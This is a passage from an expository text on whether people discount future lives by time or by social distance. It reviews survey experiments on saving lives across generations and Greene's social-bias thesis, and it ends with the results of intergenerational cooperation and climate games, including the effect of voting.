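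*Do People Favour Policies that Protect Future Generations?* (Graham, Bland and colleagues, 2017) describes one of his formats, which he used with registered voters and students. Respondents chose between two programmes that would each save 300 lives. One would save all 300 in "your generation". The other would save 100 in that generation, 100 in "your children's generation" and 100 in "your grandchildren's generation". About 80% chose the equal division.

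Taken literally, this result contradicts any positive discount rate. Suppose that a person gives each generation a fraction $d$ of the weight of the one before. The equal division is then worth

$$100\,(1 + d + d^2)$$

which is less than 300 whenever $d$ is below 1. Even the slightest discount on later generations should lead to the first programme. But temporal neutrality doesn't explain the answer either. At $d = 1$ both programmes are worth 300, and a neutral person has no reason to prefer one of them. The 80% must have liked something about the equal division itself.

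Respondents who chose the equal division because it seemed fair could still discount the future heavily. For example, someone might think it matters more to save the first hundred people in a generation than the third hundred, and value saving $n$ people in one generation in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$. The programme for the present generation is then worth $\sqrt{300}$, or 17.3, and the equal division is worth $10\,(1 + d + d^2)$, where $d$ is the weight given to each generation relative to the one before. This person prefers the equal division if $d$ is above 0.49, which means a discount rate below about 2.4% a year if a generation lasts 30 years. Frederick's result is therefore hard to reconcile with the steepest rates that Cropper and colleagues found, but a person with a moderate rate and a sense of fairness could easily have given the same answer.

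The two surveys are also compatible. A person may choose not to save 200 lives in 25 years because medicine will probably save those people anyway, and may also reject a policy that does nothing for anyone's children. That person would choose to save lives now in the Maryland survey and choose the equal division in Frederick's, while holding the same view of how much a later death matters.

Others had raised the problem before Frederick. Magnus Johannesson and Per-Olov Johansson published a test for framing effects in life-saving questions in 1997. *Discounting Beyond Death*, a later paper in an undergraduate research journal, notes that their results, like Frederick's, don't always support those of Cropper and colleagues. Christine Poulos and Dale Whittington gathered evidence from six less developed countries for *Time Preferences for Life-Saving Programs* (2000), which helps to show how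 widespread such answers are. But people in every country can doubt the forecast or have faith in technology, so asking the original kind of question in more places can't resolve the disagreement or show that the answers measure pure time preference.

Discount rates for money and clean air also depend on how the question is asked. In *How to measure time preferences*, Hardisty, Thompson and colleagues asked about gains and losses of both up to 50 years away. They compared matching, in which a person names the amount that makes two options equal, with two methods that infer the amount from a series of choices. With the choice methods, the size and order of the options could shift the rate. But people found choices easier to understand, and their choices predicted real behaviour such as smoking better than matching did. The choice method that Cropper and colleagues used was therefore reasonable,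 although different numbers might have produced different medians.

Even estimates that separate pure time preference from the allowance for growth aren't stable. In *Social Discounting, Inequality Aversion, and the Environment*, Venmans and Groom (2021) asked 363 people to choose between projects that would improve air, forests or soil at different times, and repeated the experiment with 183 more. Pure time preference was lower in questions about losses than in questions about gains, although in the Ramsey rule it is a single number that should be the same for both.

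### Three policies for three generations

Graham and colleagues adapted Frederick's generational format for a survey of nearly 10,000 British adults between 2013 and 2015. Interviewers explained that the British government was considering three health policies that cost the same, would start next year and would run for 30 years. Each would save six million lives, divided differently between "your generation", "your children's generation" and "your grandchildren's generation". Later rounds of the survey asked about 600 disastrous floods instead of six million lives.

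At first, Policy C gave equal shares to all three generations. Over half of the respondents chose it, and Graham and colleagues suspected that many had picked it just because it looked fair. They therefore changed Policy C so that its benefits grew with each generation. The table gives the shares in millions of lives or hundreds of floods.

| Policy (own, children's, grandchildren's generation) | Lives, equal shares offered | Lives, equal shares removed | Floods, equal shares offered | Floods, equal shares removed |
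|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (3, 2, 1) | 13% | 23% | 29% | 32% |
| B (0, 3, 3) | 26% | 22% | 26% | 21% |
| C (2, 2, 2) | 54% | | 40% | |
| C (1, 2, 3) | | 51% | | 40% |
| No preference | 8% | 5% | 6% | 8% |

Anyone who discounts later generations even slightly should choose Policy A, and a standard appraisal that discounts at 3.5% a year would favor it too. Only a minority of respondents chose it in any version of the survey. Graham and colleagues conclude that the public doesn't share the assumption behind such appraisals. Cropper and colleagues drew the opposite policy lesson, which shows how much can depend on the choice of survey format.

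The most informative comparison is between A and the second form of C, which are mirror images. Both save two million lives in the middle generation and are equally unequal, so a preference for equal shares gives no reason to choose one over the other. When the question was about lives, 51% chose the version that favoured the grandchildren's generation and 23% chose the version that favoured their own. The preference for later generations was much weaker, at 40% to 32%, when the question was about flood damage to buildings and roads.

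No constant discount rate, whether positive, zero or negative, can explain why C was the most popular policy in all four versions. Suppose again that each generation counts for $d$ times as much as the one before. Policy A is best if $d$ is below 1, B beats both forms of C if $d$ is above 1, and all the policies tie if $d$ is exactly 1. Half of the sample had preferences that a discount rate can't represent. People were evidently responding to the pattern of benefits. C gives something to everyone, and it's a compromise between A, which does most for the respondent's own generation, and B, which does nothing for it.

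It is also unclear whether the question is about time. Three generations of a family are usually alive together, and each policy runs for the same 30 years. The wording implies that the people saved in the grandchildren's generation will be younger than the others, but not that they will be saved later. A respondent aged 55 could reasonably read Policy A as mostly saving people in late middle age and old age, and C as mostly saving children and young adults.

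The ages of the people saved make a big difference to such choices. In the same surveys, Cropper and colleagues asked people to choose between a medical programme that would save 20-year-olds and one that would save 60-year-olds, both immediately. The median respondent judged saving one 20-year-old equal to saving seven or eight 60-year-olds. If British respondents had even a fraction of that preference, many would have chosen B or C even with no view about the distant future.

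### Stating how certain the rescue is

One problem with these questions is that respondents supply their own estimates of whether the future rescue will work. In *The Probabilistic Price of Life Across Time*, Law and colleagues (2024) told people the chance of success and varied it. Their six studies recruited 5,095 Americans through the online platform Prolific. In the first, people chose between saving one person now for certain and possibly saving ten people 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 years from now. The chance of saving the ten rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. The probability at which someone switched to saving the ten shows how much certainty they required before helping future people.

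The next study compared saving one person now with saving one person later. One version fixed the chance of saving the present person at 50% and varied the chance of saving the future one. On average, people judged the 50% chance equal to a 58.4% chance of saving someone in 100 years, or a 65.5% chance of saving someone in 100,000 years. A life a century away therefore counted for 50 / 58.4, or 0.86, of a present life. The other version fixed the future chance at 50% and varied the present one. People judged that equal to a 36.5% chance of saving someone now, which gives the later life a weight of 0.73.

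Both figures imply very low yearly rates. A third study raised the number of future people to ten. Anyone counting expected lives should have accepted about a tenth of the certainty, or 5.8% instead of 58.4%, but the average fell only to 51.8%. People paid close attention to the percentages and very little to the number of lives, so the weight per future life was far lower. The table shows what each version implies about lives 100 years away, next to the median from Maryland.

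| Question | Later lives equal to one now | Yearly discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cropper and colleagues: 100 lives now or more lives later, no chances stated | 44 to 45 | 3.8% |
| Law and colleagues: one life now at 50%, chance of saving one later life varies | 1.2 | 0.16% |
| Law and colleagues: one later life at 50%, chance of saving one life now varies | 1.4 | 0.31% |
| Law and colleagues: one life now at 50%, chance of saving ten later lives varies | 10.4 | 2.3% |
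| Law and colleagues: ten later lives at 50%, chance of saving one life now varies | 11.7 | 2.5% |

Changing one life to ten multiplies the inferred rate by between eight and fifteen. A plausible explanation is that people in both studies compared the two percentages and adjusted a little for the delay. It's unlikely that the people who answered about ten lives cared that much less about the next century.

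The averages also exclude anyone who didn't switch clearly from one side to the other at all four dates. In the second study, 154 of 489 participants did switch clearly at every date when the future chance varied, and 358 did when the present chance varied, so the two versions describe rather different groups. Anyone who always chose the present has no switching point, and close to half the Maryland sample did this. The low rates in the table therefore describe people who were willing to trade, and can't be compared directly with the Maryland median.

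Those people still leaned somewhat towards the present even when the chances were stated and the numbers were equal. Once the beneficiaries were a century away, however, further distance made little difference. The average weight on a later life fell from 0.86 at 100 years to 0.76 at 100,000. Had it fallen at a constant 0.16% a year, it would have reached practically nothing. People may see all distant strangers as much alike, or they may be unable to form a distinct idea of 100,000 years and so answer as they did for 1,000.

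The later experiments changed participants' certainty about helping the future, and Law and colleagues conclude that feeling more certain leads people to care more about future generations, rather than the other way round. This supports Frederick's suggestion that uncertainty explains much of the preference for saving lives now in ordinary life-saving questions. Stating a probability may not remove that uncertainty. A participant who reads that an action has a 90% chance of saving somebody in the year 102,000 may reasonably doubt it, and even a small doubt would be enough to produce the preference for the present that remains.

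### Family feeling or impartial concern

The generational questions have a different weakness. "Your grandchildren's generation" refers to everyone of a certain age, but it makes respondents think of particular children. A grandparent may choose Policy B for the sake of their own grandchildren and have no interest in a policy for strangers born in 2300.

Comparing parents with people without children helps test whether family feeling explains the result. In the British survey, 27% of people who had never been responsible for a child chose Policy A for lives in the version without equal shares, compared with 21% to 22% of current and past parents. After Graham and colleagues adjusted for age, health and other differences, the odds of choosing A were about one and a half times as high for non-parents as for people whose children had grown up. So family ties appear to matter. But nearly three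 quarters of non-parents still didn't choose A, the policy that did most for their own generation, and on floods they were no more likely than parents to choose it after the same adjustments. The test is imperfect because some non-parents have nieces and nephews or expect to become parents, but family feeling is still unlikely to account for most of the result.

The undergraduate paper *Discounting Beyond Death* tried to separate the two motives by asking 138 people online about their own descendants and about future generations in general. Respondents divided benefits differently in the two cases. The paper suggests that people discount as their connection to each generation weakens, and stop once the later generations are strangers. The sample is too small to establish this, but the nearly flat weights that Law and colleagues found beyond 100 years are consistent with it.

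Graham and colleagues accept that their respondents' answers probably combine family ties with a wider social ethic, but argue that the distinction matters little for a policy such as flood protection, because nobody can protect only their own descendants. This is a fair point about what people would vote for, but it doesn't help predict what they want for people with whom they will never have a connection. Someone moved by family feeling and someone moved by impartial concern would both protect Britain in 2060, but they might disagree about protecting Bangladesh in 2300, and none of the British questions asked about a case like that.

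The answers still show systematic patterns. In the surveys by Cropper and colleagues, more people chose the future programme as the number of lives it saved rose, at least over part of the range, and fewer chose it as the date moved further away. Older people leaned towards the present in both the American and the British surveys. But these question formats can't provide a rate of pure time preference, because the high figures also reflect faith in technology, doubt about the future and a refusal to trade, and the apparent preference for later generations also reflects concerns about fairness, youth and family.

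A better question would use the assumptions that isolate pure time preference in the Maryland example, such as certain rescue and equally well-off strangers. The benefits would be mirror images, as in the second British version, and would go to people of the same age. Answers might still shift with the wording. If they did, it would most likely be because most people have never decided how much a future stranger's death matters and work it out when asked. A government that wanted to follow public opinion would then have to decide for itself which considerations the question should bring to mind.

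## Whether people discount time or social distance

Someone who saves living strangers ahead of future ones may be discounting time, or may feel more distant from people they will never meet. Time and social distance usually increase together, as with a stranger born in 2200. A choice between one's own great-grandchild and a stranger alive today helps distinguish the two motives, because people who discount time would tend to favour the living stranger over the great-grandchild, and those who discount social distance would tend to do the opposite.

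In *Social bias, not time bias*, Greene (2024) argues that people neglect future strangers because of social distance rather than time. He defines a social bias as preferring, between two equally good and equally likely future benefits, the one that goes to people who feel closer. A time bias, or pure time preference, is a preference for the one that arrives sooner.

### Greene's test cases

Greene starts with people's own pleasures, which they clearly do prefer sooner rather than later. Many people offered one cookie now or two in ten hours are somewhat tempted to take the one. If they would spend those ten hours unconscious in a stasis chamber, so that the wait felt like a few seconds, most of the temptation disappears, even though the same amount of time passes. Children who ask for an early bedtime on Christmas Eve are likewise using sleep to make the wait feel shorter. On this account,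 impatience is a dislike of waiting, so it doesn't apply to the centuries after a person's death, which they won't experience as a wait.

Time bias also seems weaker when the experiences are someone else's. In *Time Bias and Altruism*, Sung recalls Parfit's observation that we feel relief when our own ordeal is over, but not when we learn that a loved one's is over. Greene cites an experiment by Caruso and colleagues (2008), in which people thought future work deserved more pay than work already done, but only when the work was their own.

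This evidence is weaker than it looks. In later experiments by Greene and colleagues, a clear majority of participants were still biased towards the future when the pleasures and pains were another person's. These experiments also compare the past with the future, whereas a choice between saving lives in 2050 and in 2150 compares two futures. Someone could care equally about a friend's past and future pain, but care more about a stranger's pain next year than about a stranger's pain in the next century.

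Greene's other cases concern events after one's own death. Tyler Cowen and Parfit asked readers to imagine dying of cancer at 21 because Cleopatra had wanted an extra helping of dessert. Any constant positive discount rate would justify that trade if the delay were long enough. Greene accepts that Cleopatra might have eaten the dessert, but doubts that she would have cared whether the victim lived in 1522 or 2022. If she had a pure time preference of 1% a year, the earlier death would have mattered to her about 145 times as much. She might, however, have given up the dessert to save someone socially closer to her, such as a future queen.

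Greene also imagines a philosopher who learns that all philosophical work will stop soon after her death and resume many years later, starting with what she and others wrote before the break. If the break lasts a century, a pure time preference of 2% a year would reduce the value of reaching those later readers by 86%. Greene thinks she has no reason to see her work as worth less because of the delay.

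These cases make a constant discount rate seem strange over centuries. But a person whose discount rate fell to zero after a hundred years could give all of Greene's answers and still be biased about time within that century. The cookie case suggests that impatience is the wrong explanation for discounting benefits to strangers, because nobody has to wait for those benefits. People may still apply a habit from their own finances, as some respondents in the surveys by Cropper and colleagues seem to have done.

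### Measuring closeness

Psychologists measure social discounting much as they measure discounting over time. Participants imagine a list of the 100 people closest to them and choose between, say, $25 for themselves and $100 for the person at a given place on the list. The experimenter varies the amounts until the two options seem equally good. A hyperbolic curve fits the answers well, so if $N$ is a person's place on the list and $k$ measures how steeply the participant discounts, the weight on that person's gain is

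$$\text{weight} = \frac{1}{1 + kN}$$

Somebody who values $100 for the 50th person on their list as much as $25 for themselves gives that person a weight of 0.25, so $k$ is 0.06. The 100th person then gets a weight of 0.14. If everyone born after 2150 feels about as close as the 100th person, their welfare has a weight of 0.14 whether they live in 2200 or in 12200. A living stranger at the same place on the list also gets 0.14. Closeness therefore explains a preference for living strangers only if people feel closer to them than to strangers born later.

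Greene suggests that closeness could explain why the yearly discount rate on lives falls as the delay gets longer. If concern drops once, between the living and everyone born later, spreading that drop over more years gives a lower yearly rate. The surveys by Cropper and colleagues don't fit this well. A single drop would make people ask for the same number of later lives in exchange for one life now, whatever the delay, but the median rose from 2.3 lives at five years to 44 at a hundred. Nearly everyone whom a programme would save in five years is also alive today and no more of a stranger than the people it would save now, so something other than closeness must have made respondents ask for 2.3 lives at that delay.

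People's answers about the far future fit Greene's account better. In the 2024 experiments where Law and colleagues told participants the chance of a rescue, participants gave a life 100,000 years from now almost as much weight as one 100 years from now.

Kinship is another way to measure closeness. Greene points out that if kinship were all that mattered, economists could calculate a discount rate from how fast it declines over generations. Rogers's evolutionary calculation gives such a rate, 2.3% a year for 30-year generations. But this rate would apply only to a person's own descendants, because the descendants of unrelated people are no more distantly related to that person in 2300 than in 2100.

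It would count against Greene's thesis if people still preferred the earlier benefit when the beneficiaries were equally close and the benefits equally certain. This is hard to test because Greene means "perceived social closeness", and he cites research suggesting that distance in time affects choices only by making people feel less close. If someone feels less close to a stranger because she will live in 2150, Greene counts the result as a social bias, but a critic could fairly call it a time bias that works through closeness. Researchers can test the thesis only if they measure closeness separately and then check whether the date still affects choices.

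### Changing only the date

In *Intertemporal Empathy Decline*, Coleman and DeSteno varied almost nothing except the date. In their first experiment, 399 Americans read about a woman named Mary who trips while jogging and breaks her ankle. Half read that this happened in 2022, and half that it happened in 2047. Mary is a stranger in both versions, but people who read the later one felt 0.23 standard deviations less distress. In a second experiment with 672 people, in which Mary has trouble breathing, the gap was 0.28 standard deviations.

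People didn't seem to think that the later Mary would suffer less. They rated her pain slightly lower, by about 0.15 of a standard deviation in each experiment, but neither difference was statistically significant. A further experiment that asked only about pain found no difference.

A change of date can reduce sympathy for a stranger, which counts modestly against Greene. He could reply that readers feel less close to a woman in 2047, and Coleman and DeSteno didn't measure closeness. Sympathy also differs from preference. In the second experiment, people who read about the later Mary felt less distress, yet they agreed more strongly that later lives should count equally (4.3 on a seven-point scale, against 3.8). Participants overall still leaned towards treating three people now over 300 people in fifty years.

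The effect on donations was small. Coleman and DeSteno offered 2,448 people the chance to give up to $20 to the Clean Air Task Force, a charity that works to reduce air pollution, and carried out the decisions of five of them. Those who read that the charity helps people in the present gave $10.50 on average, and those who read that it helps people 200 years from now gave $9.89. Lower empathy statistically accounted for the difference. But participants may also have doubted that a donation would still be doing good in two centuries, and a little doubt would be enough to reduce giving by 6%.

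A final experiment placed Mary 200 years in the future and asked some participants to spend 30 seconds picturing her face and the sounds she made. Their empathy rose to the level of people who had read about Mary in the present. The exercise therefore increases empathy for a future person. Nobody did it for the present Mary, however, and it might have raised empathy for her too, so it is uncertain whether the exercise closes the gap.

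### Changing only the group

In *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation*, Imada, Inoue and colleagues kept the timing fixed and instead varied who would come next. They divided 1,393 online participants into two groups according to whether they preferred Klee's or Kandinsky's paintings. Each participant then chose between 3,600 points and 2,700 points. Taking the larger sum cut a later participant's possible earnings by 900 points. The researchers paid one participant in ten, at 2,000 points to the pound, so choosing the smaller sum cost a paid participant 45p.

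When the later participant belonged to their own group, 58% chose the smaller sum, compared with 49% when they knew nothing about that person's group and 41% when that person belonged to the other group. A shared taste in painting is a weak bond, but it still made a difference of 17 percentage points. The pattern was similar among 1,781 Japanese participants who imagined playing the game with Japanese or Chinese successors.

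This is good evidence that social closeness affects what people leave to those who come after them. It can't show that time doesn't matter, because every successor played soon afterwards. A better test of Greene's thesis would vary both social closeness and time, comparing successors from one's own group and from another group, next year and in a hundred years.

If only social closeness mattered, people should also treat future generations about as well as living outsiders who feel equally distant. The evidence conflicts. A preprint, *Future Generations Hold the Lowest Moral Standing*, reports that future generations rank below marginalised groups of people alive now and even below non-human outgroups. But Imada and colleagues cite earlier research in which people cared less about living members of other groups than about far-future generations.

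### Students in twelve countries

The largest comparison of the two explanations is a working paper by Law, Amormino and colleagues (2026), *Social discounting outpredicts temporal discounting in intergenerational judgment*. They measured social discounting, temporal discounting, intergenerational discounting and concern for future generations in 5,801 undergraduates at 35 universities in 12 countries. Students who discounted less by social distance neglected later generations less, as did students who discounted less over time, but social discounting was the stronger predictor. In an exploratory analysis, the link between one kind of discounting and the neglect of later generations depended on the level of the other.

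This ranking gives Greene's thesis some support, but time still mattered somewhat, and Law and colleagues conclude that concern for future generations reflects both time and social distance. Social discounting might also predict better even if Greene were wrong. Social and intergenerational discounting are both measured by what a person would do for others, so a selfish student will score high on both, even one who treats present and future strangers alike. Temporal discounting is also hard to measure cleanly, and a noisy measure will predict less well, whatever role time preference plays.

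The sample covers many countries but a narrow range of people, since most undergraduates are young and childless and can expect to live through much of the next half-century. Older respondents favoured the present more in the life-saving surveys, and having children may change how close people feel to later generations. The two predictors could therefore rank differently among grandparents.

### How many generations people say should count

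Other studies measure how far ahead people think concern should reach. In *Mapping prescriptive beliefs on seventh generation stewardship*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues asked 603 Americans how many future generations "we" should have in mind when making collective decisions, counting 25 years as one generation. On a separate questionnaire, about a fifth of respondents had shown strong concern that didn't decline with distance in time. This group named 19 generations on average, and everyone else named nine. In a second sample, the averages were 14 and eight when the question was about governments.

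The question's wording probably raised these numbers. It began by describing the obligation to protect the world for future generations as a universal value that most people share, which makes it awkward to answer "none". People also disagreed more widely than the averages show, since a few gave very large numbers.

People favored the present much more when they had to divide a fixed amount of concern. Given 100 points of moral concern to divide between the present and the next 100 generations, they gave more than half to the present. When they could instead rate their obligation to each period without any limit, the average rating fell to half its present level only after about thirty generations, or 750 years. If such a rating were a weight on welfare, the discount rate would be ln 2 / 750, or 0.09% a year, almost exactly the pure time preference that Stern used. But a rating isn't really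 a weight, and the same people might behave quite differently if they had to give something up to help later generations.

The slow decline in felt obligation also fits poorly with a theory based on closeness. People born five or thirty generations from now are all strangers to the respondents, so one might expect obligation to drop early and then level off. If obligation tracked kinship, it would fall much faster, to under a thousandth after ten generations.

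Americans also think their own concern is unusual. In *Americans Underestimate National Levels of Concern for Future Generations*, Law, Young and Syropoulos asked about 500 people for their own views and a second sample of the same size to guess the views of other Americans. Both samples matched the population on age, gender, ethnicity and politics.

| Question | Average own answer | Average guess about others |
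|---|---|---|
| Generations until moral concern falls to zero | 28 | 21 |
| Generations to consider in collective decisions | 17 | 13 |
| Generations to consider in government decisions | 16 | 13 |

Law and colleagues think this shows that people misjudge others, which may discourage them from supporting long-term policies. That is plausible, but respondents may also have exaggerated their own concern, so their guesses about others could be more accurate than their answers about themselves. Some may also have guessed what a typical American thinks rather than the average, which a minority with very distant horizons could have raised.

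### The seventh generation

The idea of looking a fixed number of generations ahead is much older than these surveys. The Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, a confederacy of six Indigenous nations in North America, have a principle that people should consider how each decision will affect the seventh generation to come. Writers often attribute it to the confederacy's Great Law. The passage that Law and colleagues quote at the start of their paper on the principle calls for concern for coming generations, "even those whose faces are yet beneath the surface of the ground", but doesn't mention the number seven.

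The principle sets how far ahead people should look when making decisions and doesn't involve a discount rate. If a generation lasts 25 years, the seventh is 175 years away, and a pure time preference of 2% a year would give welfare then only 3% of the weight of welfare today. The quoted passage also refers to the unborn of "the future Nation", and so to later generations of one's own people. People who follow it extend a closeness they already feel, which is how Greene would expect concern for the future to work.

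In one of the paper's studies, Americans rated their moral concern for each of the next fifty generations from 0 to 3. Among those who were not equally concerned for all periods, the average stayed above 1 for the first seven generations and dropped to 0.92 for the eighth. Law and colleagues present this as agreement with the Haudenosaunee principle. The match is probably a coincidence, because the number seven depends on their choice of 1 as the cutoff, and another measure in the paper puts the limit of concern at about thirty generations.

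The same study tested whether concern would grow if people thought about the links between generations. Some of the roughly 1,000 participants first imagined dropping a glass bottle on a hiking trail and picking up the pieces so that nobody would get hurt. They then read and wrote about three arguments: that future people matter whenever they live, that present decisions shape their lives, and that the living are responsible for making those lives better. Their concern for future generations was about a third of a standard deviation higher than that of people who did neither exercise. The number of generations they cared about at all was also higher, by 0.37 of a standard deviation.

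Law and colleagues also describe the change as an extension of moral concern from 250 to 1,000 years, which makes it sound far larger. This is probably because average concern declines so slowly that a small increase moves the point where it crosses a threshold by centuries. The comparison group was given no exercise, and participants who had just read that future people matter could easily guess which answers the researchers hoped for. Since the exercise combined imagining with moral argument, we also can't tell how much the idea of connection contributed. Concern for the present generation rose too, so participants weren't simply shifting concern from living people to future ones.

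### Principles in seven countries

Almost all the evidence on moral concern comes from the United States. For *Two Faces of Intergenerational Justice*, Hiromitsu, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) asked 3,619 people in the United States, France, Japan, China, India, the United Arab Emirates and South Africa to rate twelve moral principles about future generations from 0 to 6. They group the principles into two broad themes, survival justice, which covers avoiding harm and preserving the world, and distributive justice, which covers fair shares between generations and the institutions that secure them.

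Survival justice had strong support everywhere, while support for distributive justice varied more. People in the four emerging economies rated both highly, but Japanese respondents favoured survival much more clearly. The duties to avoid harm and keep the world habitable don't depend on feeling close to anyone in particular, so their wide appeal suggests that concern for the future doesn't rest on closeness alone.

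The survey provides little evidence about discounting, because respondents could agree with a principle without giving anything up, and they tended to approve of most of the principles. The two themes also didn't separate reliably when the researchers analysed all the countries together. In the emerging economies, the online samples were younger and more urban than the population. People who accepted a principle didn't necessarily accept a tax rise or technology ban that a government might justify with it.

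### Why the difference matters

If people discount by date, a government can correct for it by setting pure time preference to zero when it appraises policies. That wouldn't remove a bias towards socially closer people, because a government could give every century equal weight and still care far more about its own citizens' descendants than about anyone else's. Greene proposes that economists who want their models to reflect actual preferences should at least rename the pure time preference term an "estimate of social preference", and eventually replace it with measured social discounting. The weight on future people would then depend on who they are, and wouldn't keep shrinking towards zero with time alone.

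A different kind of remedy is to make future people feel closer, but an appeal to "our grandchildren" may help some future people while leaving others out. In the game that Imada and colleagues used, the share of people who made the sacrifice was about ten percentage points higher when the beneficiaries belonged to their own group than when they had no group information, and about eight points lower than that baseline when the beneficiaries belonged to the other group. A broader sense of identity might avoid excluding people. *Social value at a distance* reports that people who identify more strongly with all of humanity discount less by social distance, but this correlation doesn't show that encouraging such an identity would change anyone's choices.

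Favoring people who are close to us is also easier to defend than favoring people who live sooner. Most people think that a parent may save their own child before a stranger, and far fewer would say that someone matters less because they will be born in 2150. But even if such partiality is justified, it covers only people we are actually close to. It gives a parent in Maryland no reason to put a stranger in California ahead of a stranger born in 2150, unless living at the same time is a bond that justifies special concern.

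## Experiments in which one group decides for the next

What later generations inherit, such as a fishery or a climate, usually depends on the choices of many people, each of whom has to guess what the others will do. Surveys leave this out, because a respondent who picks a programme that saves future lives can assume that the government will carry it out. Several research teams have therefore paid people to play games in which one group's choices determine what the next group gets.

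### The Intergenerational Goods Game

Hauser, Rand and colleagues designed the best-known of these games for *Cooperating with the future* (2014) and ran it online with paid volunteers in the United States. Five players form a generation and share a pool of 100 units. Each player privately takes between 0 and 20 units, worth 5 cents each. If the five take no more than 50 units in total, the pool refills to 100 for another generation of five. If they take more, the pool is gone for good and every later generation earns nothing. After each generation there is an 80% chance that another follows, so a game lasts five generations on average.

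A player who takes 10 units instead of 20 gives up 50 cents, and the benefit goes to strangers who can't return the favour. Even so, 68% of players took 10 units or fewer. But of the 18 games that went on to a second generation, only 4 still had a full pool by then. Two did in the third generation and none in the fourth.

Most groups that exhausted the pool did so because a minority of players took more than 10 units. If everyone else takes exactly 10, a single player who takes more pushes the group over the limit. When each player has a 68% chance of taking 10 or less, all five do so only 15% of the time ($0.68^5$). Slightly more groups than that, 4 of 18 (22%), stayed within the limit, probably because some players took less than 10 and left room for others.

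Larger groups wouldn't necessarily do better. One person matters less in a group of a million, but if 32% of the members take 20 units each, the rest can take only about 5 each to keep the average at 10.

Doubts about the other players can also discourage people who do care about the next group. A player who is sure that the other four will take 10 units each can save the pool by taking 10 instead of 20, which means giving up 50 cents. If the next group exists and also takes 50 units, its members earn $2.50 in total. Allowing for the chance that there is no next group, the sacrifice is worth $2 to them on average. But if each of the other four players has only a 68% chance of taking 10, all four do so about 21% of the time, and the expected benefit falls to about 43 cents. Since that is less than the 50 cents given up, even a player who cared as much about the next group as about themselves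 might reasonably take 20 units.

### What a binding vote changed

In another version of the game, each of the five players proposed an amount, and everyone in the group then received the median (middle) proposal. Selfish players should still propose 20, because the benefits of restraint go to other people, but all 20 pools survived in every generation.

The vote worked in two ways. It let three people who wanted to hold back overrule two who didn't, and it raised the share of players who chose 10 or fewer from 68% to 88%. The table separates the two effects by showing the chance that a group of five saves the pool, assuming that players choose independently and that those who hold back take exactly 10.

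| Share of players choosing 10 or fewer | Everyone takes what they choose | Everyone gets the median |
|---|---|---|
| 68%, as without a vote | 15% | 81% |
| 88%, as with a vote | 53% | 99% |

On these figures, the counting rule alone would have saved most of the pools. Hauser and colleagues say reassurance explains the rise to 88%. Many people will make a sacrifice if others do too, and the vote guarantees that nobody in the group ends up with less than the rest.

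A less flattering explanation is that voting for restraint costs little. A proposal of 10 costs the voter money only when it decides the outcome. If the other four each have a 68% chance of voting for restraint, that happens 28% of the time, so the expected cost is 14 cents instead of 50. Some of the extra support may therefore come from people who like to do the right thing when it costs them little, though their motive makes no difference to the next group.

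The vote also held up fairly well when players had to take less to save the pool. Each time Hauser and colleagues lowered the limit by 10 units, the chance of saving a pool fell by about 15 percentage points. The vote failed in a version that bound only three of the five players. Those three had to accept the median of their proposals, while the other two took what they liked. When the researchers simulated 15 generations from the choices people had made, 1.5% of the pools survived under this partial vote and 84% under the full one. They compare the partial vote to the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty that bound only some countries.

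A later experiment also found that voting helps, but its players appeared less generous. *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous* (Balmford, Marino and Hauser, 2023) used a limit of 40 units, so a fair share was 8 and holding back cost 60 cents. Only 2 of 12 groups saved the pool without a vote, compared with 28 of 32 with one. Among players without a vote, 52% took a fair share or less, so nearly half took more, rather than a small minority.

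Balmford and colleagues also tested how much the median rule achieves on its own. When they applied it in simulations to choices people had made without a vote, the share of pools saved rose only from 19% to 33%. Real voting saved 90%, so most of the improvement came from people choosing differently. When players knew only that the limit lay somewhere between 30 and 50 units, 8% of pools were saved without a vote, 56% with the simulated median rule and 78% with real voting. In that case, most of the improvement came from the rule restraining heavy takers.

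### One person deciding, or three

*Intragenerational conflict undermines cooperation with the future*, a preprint by Bayle, Pinçon and colleagues (2026), is the clearest test of whether cooperation with future generations fails because of conflict between generations or within them. The researchers recruited visitors to public science events in Montpellier, France, for a game of five generations with a pool of 60 units and a limit of 30. In one version, a single person decided for each generation. In the other, three people each took up to 20 units without talking to one another. The researchers set the payments so that holding back cost each person €4.50 in both versions.

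When one person decided for the first generation, 97.8% kept within the limit. When groups of three decided, 69.9% of members took no more than their share, which is too few to protect the resource because all three usually have to hold back. The researchers' simplest estimate is that the resource would last 4.7 of the five generations with one decision-maker and 1.7 with three. In simulations based on the actual amounts taken, it lasted somewhat longer with three, because some players took far less than their share and offset those who took too much.

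Visitors were randomly assigned to the two versions, so a general indifference to later players can't explain the difference. Bayle and colleagues offer two explanations. People may care about later players but expect the others in their group to take too much, which would make their own restraint pointless. Or they may care less than they seem to when they decide alone, and use the presence of others as an excuse. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, because nobody asked the players what they expected the others to do. The visitors were probably keener on protecting the environment than most people, so 97.8% is likely higher than a random sample would give, but this doesn't affect the comparison between one decision-maker and three.

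### Climate games with delayed benefits

Another set of experiments measures how much people will pay to prevent a loss, rather than how much they take from a pool. *Delayed Gratification Hurts Climate Change Cooperation* (Jacquet 2013) describes one that Jacquet and colleagues in Germany and Canada ran with groups of six. Each player received €40 and, in each of ten rounds, could put some of it into a shared climate account, which paid for newspaper advertisements about protecting the climate. If the group put in at least €120 in total, it earned a further €45 per player. If it fell short, it had a 90% chance of losing this bonus. Players kept whatever they hadn't paid in.

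The researchers varied what happened to the bonus. Some groups would receive it in cash the next day, and others after seven weeks. For a third set, the money would go towards planting oak trees, which would store carbon and provide timber for later generations.

In *Activating the legacy motive mitigates intergenerational discounting in the climate game* (2020), Hurlstone, Price and colleagues repeated the next-day and tree-planting versions with 180 people at an Australian university, using the same amounts in Australian dollars. They added a version in which players read messages about their legacy. The table combines their results with those of the original experiment, as reported in *People don't put a high value on climate protection* (2013), a Max Planck Society press release.

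| What happens to the bonus | Jacquet: groups reaching the target | Average paid in per group | Hurlstone: groups reaching the target | Average paid in per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash for the players the next day | 7 of 10 | €108 | 9 of 10 | $117 |
| Cash for the players after seven weeks | 4 of 10 | €83 | | |
| Trees | 0 of 11 | €57 | 2 of 10 | $77 |
| Trees, with legacy messages | | | 7 of 10 | $105 |

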